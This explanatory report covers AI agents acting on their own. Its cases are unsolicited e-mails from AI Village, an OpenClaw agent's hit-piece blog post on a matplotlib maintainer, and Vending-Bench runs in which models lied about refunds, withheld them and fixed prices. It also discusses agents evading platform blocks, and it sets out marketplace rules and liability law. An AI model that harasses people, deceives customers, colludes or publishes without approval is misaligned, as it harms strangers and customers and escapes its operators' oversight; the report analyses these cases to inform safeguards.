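Pike was furious and posted the message online. Van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov, also complained, according to AI Village's own summary in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. The note to Pike had a clear notice at the bottom that it came from an AI system, but that did not make it welcome. It also gave the sender's name as "Claude Opus 4.5", and some people blamed Anthropic, which was not involved in running the experiment.

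Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that he expected the e-mails to have wasted very little time. He is probably right about each recipient, but if 300 people spend a minute each on a message, they lose five hours in total. Someone at Sage could have reviewed all 300 messages in the same time, instead of leaving that work to the recipients, and would have had good reason to stop the agents after reading the first few.

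Binksmith also admitted that Sage should have acted earlier. Sage changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited e-mail, and the agents started designing a service that people could choose to join. Willison first thought it would be better to take away their e-mail accounts, but then realised that agents with free use of a computer could open new accounts elsewhere, so some instruction was necessary. Sage could still limit the existing accounts to approved recipients and use the prompt to discourage workarounds.

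Willison's main objection is that an e-mail from an agent takes up a stranger's time even if it is accurate, and he thinks a person should decide whether to send it. In AI Village, the agent chose the message and the recipients. Many companies also send unsolicited e-mail automatically, but someone at the company normally makes those choices.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

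matplotlib requires a human to be involved in every new code contribution, which keeps the workload manageable for volunteers. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that he spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to use anyway.

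The agent's post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is one person's impression of a scattered discussion, but readers who saw only the accusation would plausibly believe it, since checking it meant reading a long exchange about software.

The news site Ars Technica then made things worse by publishing an article on the dispute with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. He suspects that a chatbot made them up because it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI programs. The site took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. An editor could have prevented the mistake by checking them against Shambaugh's blog. The agent did not cause the mistake, but it shows how a false claim about a private person can multiply online.

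The operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data safe. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

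These precautions protected the operator but not the people the agent dealt with. They also made it harder for a model's developer to notice the abuse. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh considered whether someone had told the agent to attack him or whether it had decided to do so under the influence of its "soul" document, a file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality. The default version includes instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help, along with the line "This file is yours to evolve." An agent with those instructions could treat a rejection as an obstacle to get around.

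Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a person or the agent made the decision, because an agent that will publish such a post is dangerous either way. One reader commented that the difference matters a great deal. Shambaugh adds that ChatGPT and Claude refuse requests of this kind on their own websites. But a person could have got around a refusal by asking for an emotional argument against discrimination instead of an attack.

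The remedy depends on whether a person ordered the attack. If someone did, the agent was a tool for harassment, and the most useful step would be to find that person. If the agent acted by itself, requiring approval before it published to its blog could have stopped the post. Either way, the damage to Shambaugh is the same, and he had nobody to contact while the post was spreading.

### What agents do when told to do whatever it takes

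In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance. According to Andon Labs' findings, reported in an Inc. newsletter, Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in February 2026, lied to customers about refunds and to suppliers about exclusivity, and agreed on prices with rivals.

In one case, Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. According to *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a Sky News article, it congratulated itself at the end of the year on saving hundreds of dollars through "refund avoidance". Even if it saved $900, that would be only about a ninth of its final balance of $8,017, so most of the money came from elsewhere. Andon Labs attributes the balance to the agent's skill at negotiating, setting prices and finding suppliers, though the agent also lied in some of those negotiations.

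In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised an agreement among rival machines that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. When a rival ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised the price of its own by 75%. Only the last tactic is ordinary business, since a shop may charge more when goods are scarce.

Later models' behavior varied between releases. The table combines Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and September results with a report on Claude Opus 5 by the business magazine Inc. Russia.

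| Model | Towards customers and suppliers | Towards rival machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Withheld refunds; lied about exclusivity | Fixed prices; misled rivals about suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | No deception found | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Invented a competing supplier's lower quote | Proposed price-fixing; planned to make a rival dependent on it |
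| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Ignored valid refund requests; invented lower quotes | Took part in cartels in all six games; broke 11 agreements |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Made up past prices; misrepresented agreed terms | No collusion |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | Kept goods it had not paid for | No collusion |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | Hid duplicate shipments as a written policy | No collusion |

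In the July games, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed a cartel in which nobody would sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle. The bottles cost $1.50, so each sale would earn at least 65 cents. As soon as the other agents agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

If three machines split sales of 30 bottles a day, each would earn $6.50 by keeping to the price agreement. A machine that undercut the others by a cent and took every sale would earn $19.20, so each agent had a strong reason to cheat. Sol broke the agreement first. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it cut its price to $2.14 the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus. The management accepted complaints throughout the games but never acted on any.

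Opus 5 also offered its rivals wholesale discounts if they kept their retail prices at the level it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored messages from people who were owed refunds, such as one for $3.50. These customers lost as much money as they would have if it had lied to them.

The September models are the first in the table that did not collude. That is encouraging, but Andon Labs ran only four Arena games with them. If they colluded in a third of their games, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no collusion in four games. All three models also deceived suppliers, so models may have improved only in how they treat competitors.

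The other comparisons also rest on few runs. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many e-mails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs found that this didn't fully explain the gap, because Fable 5's rate of e-mails about coordination was still more than twice Opus 4.8's after adjusting for the number of e-mails sent.

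An agent could do well without misconduct. GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to fix prices and finished ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena. Opus 4.8, which gave up most of the earlier deception, did poorly on its own, but mostly for reasons other than its honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high and often left its machine nearly empty.

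### Did the models think it was a game?

All of these customers were simulated, and the models often recognised this. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Cheating a simulated customer doesn't show that a model would cheat a real one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* makes the same point about Opus 5.

*Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, by thezvi, quotes Andon Labs describing Opus 4.6 as "incredibly motivated to win" when put in a game like Vending-Bench. The instruction to do whatever it takes also encourages a model to treat the simulated year as a contest. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers consider the benchmark a source of individual observations, not a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

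But the belief that nothing is real can't explain everything the models did. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If that belief had removed all its limits, it would have had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, such as fraud, but accepts vaguer kinds, such as hinting to a competitor about prices. A simpler possibility is that its training covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

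Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later it considered proposing a price-fixing agreement and calling it "market stabilization". It had already called price-fixing illegal, so more information about competition law would probably not have helped.

Opus 4.8 showed restraint for a different reason. When it declined to collude, it was usually because the simulation might punish it. It had information that other agents could report unfair behaviour. It once considered whether it would get into trouble, then joined a cartel and raised its drink prices by about 34%. A model that behaves well to avoid punishment may behave badly wherever it expects nobody to check.

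Results from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggest that behaviour in the simulation can carry over to real business. Andon Labs found that the model refused on ethical grounds to collude in Vending-Bench. The same model ran Anthropic's office shop for part of the second phase, when the agents' main fault was giving refunds too generously. It was accommodating in both settings, though this is a single case and the shop's customers were office colleagues.

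A model can also behave better because it knows it is being tested, as Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment. The model that misbehaved in the simulation might therefore behave better or worse in a real shop.

Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist, told Sky News that the models people normally use are harder to push into scheming because developers train them further before release. That is somewhat reassuring for chatbots that answer questions, but Opus 4.6 was itself a model that Anthropic sold to the public, and businesses can give it a profit goal, a bank account and months of work.

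Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can do so reliably. An agent running a real shop encounters customers only as text in its prompt, much as it does in a simulation. If it mistook real customers for simulated ones, it might withhold their refunds.

Andon Labs could run the same model in Vending-Bench with a different instruction, such as to make as much money as possible while keeping every promise. If the deception disappeared, the wording of the goal would have been a large part of the cause. Andon Labs could also compare the refunds its real agents promise in the boutique with the ones they pay. This comparison would take longer, but it would measure what matters to customers.

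### Why the harm happened

These cases have different causes and need different remedies. The wrong facts in AI Village's e-mails were errors, and better models will probably make fewer of them. Grok's sponsors and Luna's statements about the lease were made up, with the model filling a gap with something that sounded right. An operator can prevent many such inventions by allowing certain claims only when the harness finds a matching record, such as a signed contract or a payment.

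A profit goal without limits best explains the simulated misconduct, because withholding refunds directly raised the score. It explains much less of the harm to real people. The agents that wrote to Pike and attacked Shambaugh could contact strangers or publish without asking. Their goals were vague, well-meaning and unrelated to making money, so a rule to earn profits honestly would not have stopped them.

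The operators' inattention made both cases worse. The person behind MJ Rathbun left it running after the attack, and Sage had seen the earlier e-mails but had not changed the instructions. But AI Village shows that watching agents is not enough to prevent harm. Its agents work in public, and anyone can replay what they did that day, yet the e-mail to Pike still went out because spectators who see a message being written cannot stop it.

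Requiring human approval before an agent contacts someone for the first time or publishes something would have covered the e-mails and the blog post. These checks need not slow down routine trade. A shop's agent could answer customers who write to it and reorder from known suppliers without approval, while a person checks its first message to a stranger and any public statement about a named individual.

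## What do online platforms allow such agents to do?

Amazon lets its sellers use AI agents if the agents identify themselves and stop when Amazon tells them to. eBay bars all automated access without its permission. Both marketplaces can refuse an agent even when the account holder wants to use it. US courts have only begun to consider how far a platform can enforce such rules, and the main case, Amazon v. Perplexity, was still going on in December 2026.

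### Selling on Amazon and eBay

Independent sellers on Amazon accept a contract called the Business Solutions Agreement. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, a notice on its seller forum, announced a new Agent Policy for automated systems. EcommerceBytes reports that Amazon told sellers about the change on February 17. Sellers accepted it by continuing to sell after March 4.

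Amazon's policy covers any "automated software or AI agents" that use its services, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*. A simple program that adjusts prices every hour therefore seems to fall under the same rules as an agent that runs the whole shop. Despite its title, EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* describes rules that permit automated systems as long as they identify themselves, follow the policy and stop using Amazon's services if Amazon asks.

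None of the three duties requires a person to approve each price or listing. The duty to stop is harder for a business that runs unattended, because the operator needs a reliable way to shut the agent off and then someone to do its work by hand. Pope warns in *Amazon Services Business Solutions Agreement Updates Require Immediate Seller Compliance* that sellers who break the rules could lose access to Amazon's services or face other enforcement. He has some reason to stress the danger, since his site makes its money advising Amazon sellers, but losing access is the obvious penalty for a marketplace to use.

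The same update prohibits sellers from using Amazon's materials to train or improve AI models. An agent can presumably still read its own sales report to decide what to reorder, but an operator who trained a better agent on a year of such reports would be much more likely to break the rule.

eBay's rule is stricter. It posted a new user agreement on January 20, 2026, which took effect for existing users on February 20, as Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, reported first. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* quotes the clause, which forbids robots, scrapers and "other automated means" without eBay's permission. As examples it gives agents that buy for a customer, bots driven by language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

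The words "other automated means" in eBay's rule also cover an agent that lists goods or answers buyers, although most of the press coverage was about shopping agents. The operator of such an agent needs eBay's permission even if the agent has an approval gate. The gate takes the agent out of the rule's last example, but the agent is still an automated means of using the site.

eBay does give permission to some. It has worked with OpenAI on a trial of Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that the ban does not apply to it. A company the size of OpenAI can negotiate that kind of exception. Someone who has given an agent $100 and a website probably can't.

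| Platform and rule | May an agent use an account? | Must it identify itself? | Must a person approve its actions? | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, for sellers (March 4, 2026) | Yes, on Amazon's conditions | Yes | Not among the three basic duties | Order to stop; loss of access |
| Amazon, for shoppers (Conditions of Use) | Only if Amazon agrees | Amazon expects it to | The shopper's approval isn't enough | Amazon blocks the agent |
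| eBay, for all users (February 20, 2026) | Only with eBay's permission | Labelling alone isn't enough | The ban names orders without human review | eBay tells named companies' bots to stay out |

### Publishing in bulk

Publishing platforms have focused more on the volume and purpose of uploads than on whether a person or an agent makes them. In March 2024 Google added "scaled content abuse", the production of many pages mainly to rank higher in search results, to its spam policies. The policy applies whether people or software write the pages, and Google can rank them lower or omit them from results. In September 2023 Amazon limited new titles on its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, to three a day per account, and told publishers to inform it when a book contained AI-generated text.

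Publishing 11 articles in a day, as Webby Wisp's agent did on Dev.to, does not by itself break Google's rule, which depends on the purpose of the pages. But an agent with a revenue target and no readers has a strong incentive to write pages for search engines, which is close to the conduct the rule describes. If Google ranks a page lower, the operator may find out late, because the page looks the same to the agent and most of these agents already had few visitors.

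Smaller communities can set stricter rules. Matplotlib, for example, requires a human to be involved in each contribution. Scott Shambaugh could apply that rule to MJ Rathbun because he knew it was an agent. A volunteer who can't tell whether a contributor is an agent has to judge each contribution on its merits, which takes much longer than the agent took to write it.

### Paying

An operator can limit an agent's spending more easily than its access to websites. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched on September 8, 2026, shops with a single-use card from Stripe's Link service, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. The card number works for only one purchase, so a shop that stores it or a thief who copies it can't charge it again.

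Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse asks its user to confirm sensitive actions and that a second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends online. Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords and payment details without seeing them. If so, a stranger who manipulated Muse could not get it to reveal those details, but might still get it to buy the wrong thing.

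A single-use card suits a person buying one stroller, but an agent that restocks a shop would need a new card for every order. That is fine if the harness creates the cards automatically within a budget, but tedious if a person has to confirm each one. A prepaid card like Tally's is simpler, although one bad order could use up the whole balance.

These controls don't require merchants to sell to an agent. Amazon blocked Muse within two weeks of its launch, even though Muse had a limited card, a confirmation step and a customer who wanted the goods.

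### How Amazon shut out Muse

Amazon began blocking Meta's AI agent Muse on September 20, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the agent's shopping (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to.

Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience when agents do the buying. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse would use the store, that the agent did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta disputes the claim about login details. Amazon also objected that agents skip the personal recommendations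 on its pages. Better security would not settle that objection, since a customer who sends an agent has chosen not to look at the recommendations.

Amazon has a shopping agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites. Amazon says that the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so it is asking Meta to do roughly what it claims to do itself. But opting out is easy for Amazon and harder for a small shop, because the owner has to know that the agent exists. One seller complained on Amazon's forum that the company showed products against brands' wishes, while sellers couldn't use automated tools to collect data even on their own listings.

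TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon, which is blocking Meta's Muse, also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

### Why an honest agent is easier to block

The easiest way for a website to recognise an agent is to check the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. The visitor's software writes this label, so it can be false. One line of settings can block an agent that labels itself truthfully, but not one that sends the same label as an ordinary Chrome browser.

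eBay's other measure has the same weakness. Its robots.txt, a public file that tells automated visitors which parts of a site to leave alone, has carried a policy against buying agents since late 2025. According to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*, the file names companies including Perplexity and Anthropic. Software can simply ignore it. The file keeps out companies that care about their reputation and does nothing about the rest.

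To find a disguised agent, a website has to check for signs that are harder to fake, such as whether a visit comes from a data centre or a home connection, and whether the visitor clicks faster or more regularly than people do. Muse runs on a virtual machine instead of the customer's own computer, which might have helped Amazon spot it despite the missing label. These checks also flag some human customers, such as those browsing through a company network, so a website that relies on them will turn away some buyers.

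If a platform blocks labelled agents but not disguised ones, developers have good reason to disguise theirs, and the platform ends up with the agents it knows least about. Amazon's policy for sellers reduces this incentive by allowing agents that identify themselves to stay. Sellers also have more to lose than anonymous visitors, because Amazon knows who holds each account and can close it. A seller who disguises an agent risks the whole business to avoid the fairly light duty of identifying it.

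### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. The browser runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the browser.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have identified it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon had blocked the Assistant once.

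In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do,
3. obtained information in this way,
4. got it from a protected computer, which covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and
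5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the conduct while the case continues. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court indicated that it was a close call before granting the injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity's agents from protected parts of Amazon's site, prohibited Perplexity from creating or using accounts for that purpose, and required it to destroy the data it had obtained.

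According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), Judge Chesney issued the order on March 9, 2026, but gave Perplexity seven days to appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it on March 16. The ban therefore seems never to have applied.

On August 4 the appeals court overturned the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for all three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon would probably fail on the first of the five points. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool that the user uses to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but on the evidence so far, that did not amount to Perplexity itself accessing Amazon's servers.

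Judge Smith's second reason was that the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts read its ambiguities in favour of the accused. If Perplexity's access were illegal, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise people who shop with a browser.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, which would damage customers' goodwill. But customers had chosen to use the Assistant and might well blame it instead of the store. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

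On September 10, the full court refused Amazon's request to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin, it relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

The case then returned to the district court. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would fit the August ruling, since employees who use the tool themselves can't point to a customer as the real user. By December 1 the judge had cut some claims but let Amazon proceed over the iPhone and iPad version, as Eslinger reports in *Amazon's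 iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, possibly because this version works differently. If it loads Amazon's pages on Perplexity's servers, the argument that only the user's machine contacts Amazon would fail.

### Is the user's permission enough?

Perplexity argues that the customer chooses which software opens their account, which holds their orders, address and payment details. It compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari, which fills in an address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. It also argues that any intention behind a purchase is the customer's. Perplexity suspects Amazon's motives too, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

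Amazon replies that Safari displays pages, while the Assistant decides where to click, on instructions from Perplexity's servers. It argues that customers can share their own information but can't give others access to Amazon's store, and that they agreed to the store's terms when they opened their accounts. An Amazon spokesperson said shopping agents should respect a store's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's.

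Amazon's best precedent is a 2016 decision by the same appeals court. Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's social networks, and it sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' consent. The court held that the users' permission no longer protected the company once Facebook told it to stop, and that it was liable for breaking the hacking law because it carried on.

The August ruling doesn't contradict this. In the earlier case, the judges assumed that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether the access was authorised. In the new one, they decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not have to decide whose permission counts. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a user's consent is enough. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

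McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but thinks Perplexity may still lose on other grounds. In comments on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman says that if websites can exclude visitors by contract, ordinary people may take on serious legal risk by using a browser feature without reading the terms. But he also finds it hard to say why the law should ignore Amazon's wishes, which the company had made perfectly clear.

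Amazon seems to have the better argument about whether it may keep Perplexity's agent off its site. A customer can let an agent use their data and money, but it would be odd if that consent also required a store to serve the agent. Perplexity has the better argument about the remedy, because stores usually deal with broken rules by closing the account or suing for breach of contract, and using an anti-hacking law is a severe response.

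### What carries over to agents that sell

The ruling offers little protection to operators of selling agents. It protected a company that makes a tool by finding that the person using the tool is the one who enters the site. An operator who runs an agent on their own seller account is the person using the tool. Whether a user's permission is enough is hardly at issue, because the user is also the seller, who has accepted Amazon's Agent Policy. Contract and liability law determine what an operator owes when such an agent breaks a rule.

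Comet runs on the customer's computer, and the judges stressed that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Many business agents run in the cloud instead. If a service such as Polsia logged in to a marketplace from its own servers on behalf of thousands of customers, its position would be much closer to Power Ventures's than to Perplexity's. The judges said they were not deciding cases in which a company has more control over its agent.

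The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* predicts that platforms will rely more on contracts with their users. These are easier to enforce against sellers than against shoppers. Amazon can suspend a seller immediately without going to court, but to enforce its terms against shoppers in court, it would have to find and sue many of them, which it would hardly want to do.

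### When one account is the whole business

A suspension is worst for a business that sells in only one place. The invented shop with $3,000 in monthly sales had $1,100 left each month after paying for goods and fees. If all its sales went through one marketplace account, a month's suspension would cost it that $1,100. It would still owe $500 in rent and couldn't sell the stock it had already bought. If half its sales came through its own website, it would lose $550 and could sell some of the stock there.

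Online businesses run by agents tend to depend on a few accounts. Felix, for example, needs Stripe to take payments and X to reach buyers. If the business loses an account, the agent will have trouble recovering it, because a person usually opened it and the platform will probably ask that person to respond. If the agent handles the e-mail, that person may not notice the message for days.

An agent with a profit goal might respond to a suspension by opening a second account, which could make things worse because it would look to the platform like a banned seller trying to get around the ban. The harness should therefore stop the agent and alert a person as soon as a platform refuses a login. The operator should also keep the customer list and product data somewhere the platform can't lock.

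## Who answers in law for what the agent does?

In nearly every case so far, the operator has been legally responsible for what the agent did. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't own property, owe money or be a defendant, so a court has to attribute its acts to a person or a company. Courts in Canada and Germany have held businesses responsible for false statements by their chatbots, while a Chinese court refused to hold a developer to a promise its chatbot had made. There is much less law on agents that harm strangers, and on how much blame should pass to the companies that made the model and the harness.

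### Contracts made by software

US rules for contracts made by software predate language models. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The act covers programs that start an action or respond to messages "without review or action by an individual", which describes a shop's agent well.

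Under the act, whatever such a program does is treated as done by the person using it. Two programs can make a contract with each other even if nobody knew about the deal or read its terms, so an operator can't get out of a sale by showing that no one at the company knew about it. A contract normally requires an intention to make it, and the drafters found that intention in the programming and use of the machine.

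The act protects customers from their own mistakes better than it protects operators from their agents' mistakes. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from an agent can cancel if the agent gave no chance to correct the error. The customer must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. An operator whose agent makes the same mistake has no such right and usually must rely on the general law of mistake. The drafters wanted to encourage safeguards such as a confirmation screen, which removes the customer's special right to cancel.

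The word "agent" can mislead here because in law it usually means a person who acts for someone else. An employer can sometimes disown a deal that a human agent had no authority to make. The drafters called an electronic agent a tool with no will of its own. On that view, it has no authority to exceed, so a business can't disown its deals on that ground. The drafters expected that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt. The act also doesn't make illegal deals valid, so it would not have made Claudius's onion contract valid.

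### What the Air Canada case decided

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the reduction.

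In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for a customer in a dispute over a fare reduction. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, which covered the C$650.88 difference between the fare paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees.

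The ruling is narrower than its reputation. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* presents it as establishing that companies are liable for their AI systems' statements, intentional or not. But Rivers applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, under which the customer has to show that

1. the company owed the customer a duty of care,
2. its statement was untrue or misleading,
3. it made the statement negligently,
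4. the customer reasonably relied on it, and
5. the customer lost money as a result.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. A company that could show careful testing would have a better defence on the third point, negligence. The fifth point, loss, also excludes many errors. PYMNTS describes a support bot at Cursor, an AI coding company, that told a developer in April 2025 about a one-device limit that did not exist. Under the Moffatt test, the developer would have a claim only after losing money by believing the bot.

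### Rulings from 2026

A German court went further on May 12, 2026, in a case about a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments. A user asked whether the company's two directors, doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot said they were. Neither had a specialist qualification, and two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them don't exist.

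The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify over false answers from the company's chatbot and has published the judgment. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no person had decided on the answers. It also argued that it could not have foreseen the error, because an outside firm had trained the chatbot on accurate texts, and that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments and treated the answers as the company's own conduct, because the company had put the chatbot into use and had enough influence over it. The judges saw evidence of that influence in how easily Aesthetify had stopped the false answers after the complaint, with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist.

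Unlike Moffatt, the association did not have to prove that the company had been careless or that anyone had lost money. Aesthetify must stop making the claims and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* points out that a company will often learn of a violation only from the faulty answer, because it can hardly foresee every reply.

The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes the false answer with leading questions. That matters for AI-run shops, whose customers have spent weeks trying to trick the agent. The judgment may also change. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists it as not final in June, with a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed.

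The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took a different view in January 2026. A chatbot had invented a university campus and promised to pay if it was wrong. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, puts the promised sum at 100,000 yuan. The user sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI can't make a binding promise by itself, and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to speak for the company. Liang reports that the judgment is final.

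This reasoning would give the owner of an AI-run shop little protection. Unlike a developer that offers a general chatbot to the public, the owner has given the agent work similar to settling claims by letting it set prices and handle complaints. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American court decision in a similar case as of June 2026.

### A cheap lamp, an unpaid refund and a false review

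Suppose an agent runs an online shop in California while the owner is on holiday. It sells a lamp for less than the shop paid, promises a customer a refund that it never sends, and posts a five-star review from an invented customer. The owner knows about none of this.

If an agent sells a lamp for too little, the owner probably still has to deliver it. The sale counts as the owner's own, even if nobody reviewed it. The owner might be able to cancel under the law of mistake, but that depends on why the price was low. Say the lamp cost the shop $80. If the agent wrote $12 instead of $120 by mistake, the buyer had reason to suspect an error, and a court might undo the sale. If a customer talked the agent down to $60, the price was not a mistake, and the owner has made a bad bargain and loses $20. A customer who got the discount with forged documents, as happened in the Wall Street Journal's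 newsroom, would have a much weaker claim to the lamp because of the fraud.

If the buyer is an agent too, it is unclear whose suspicion counts. Singapore's highest court faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, found no knowledge of the mistake and held that the trades were binding. This approach suits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but someone who writes instructions for a language model can't know which prices it will later accept.

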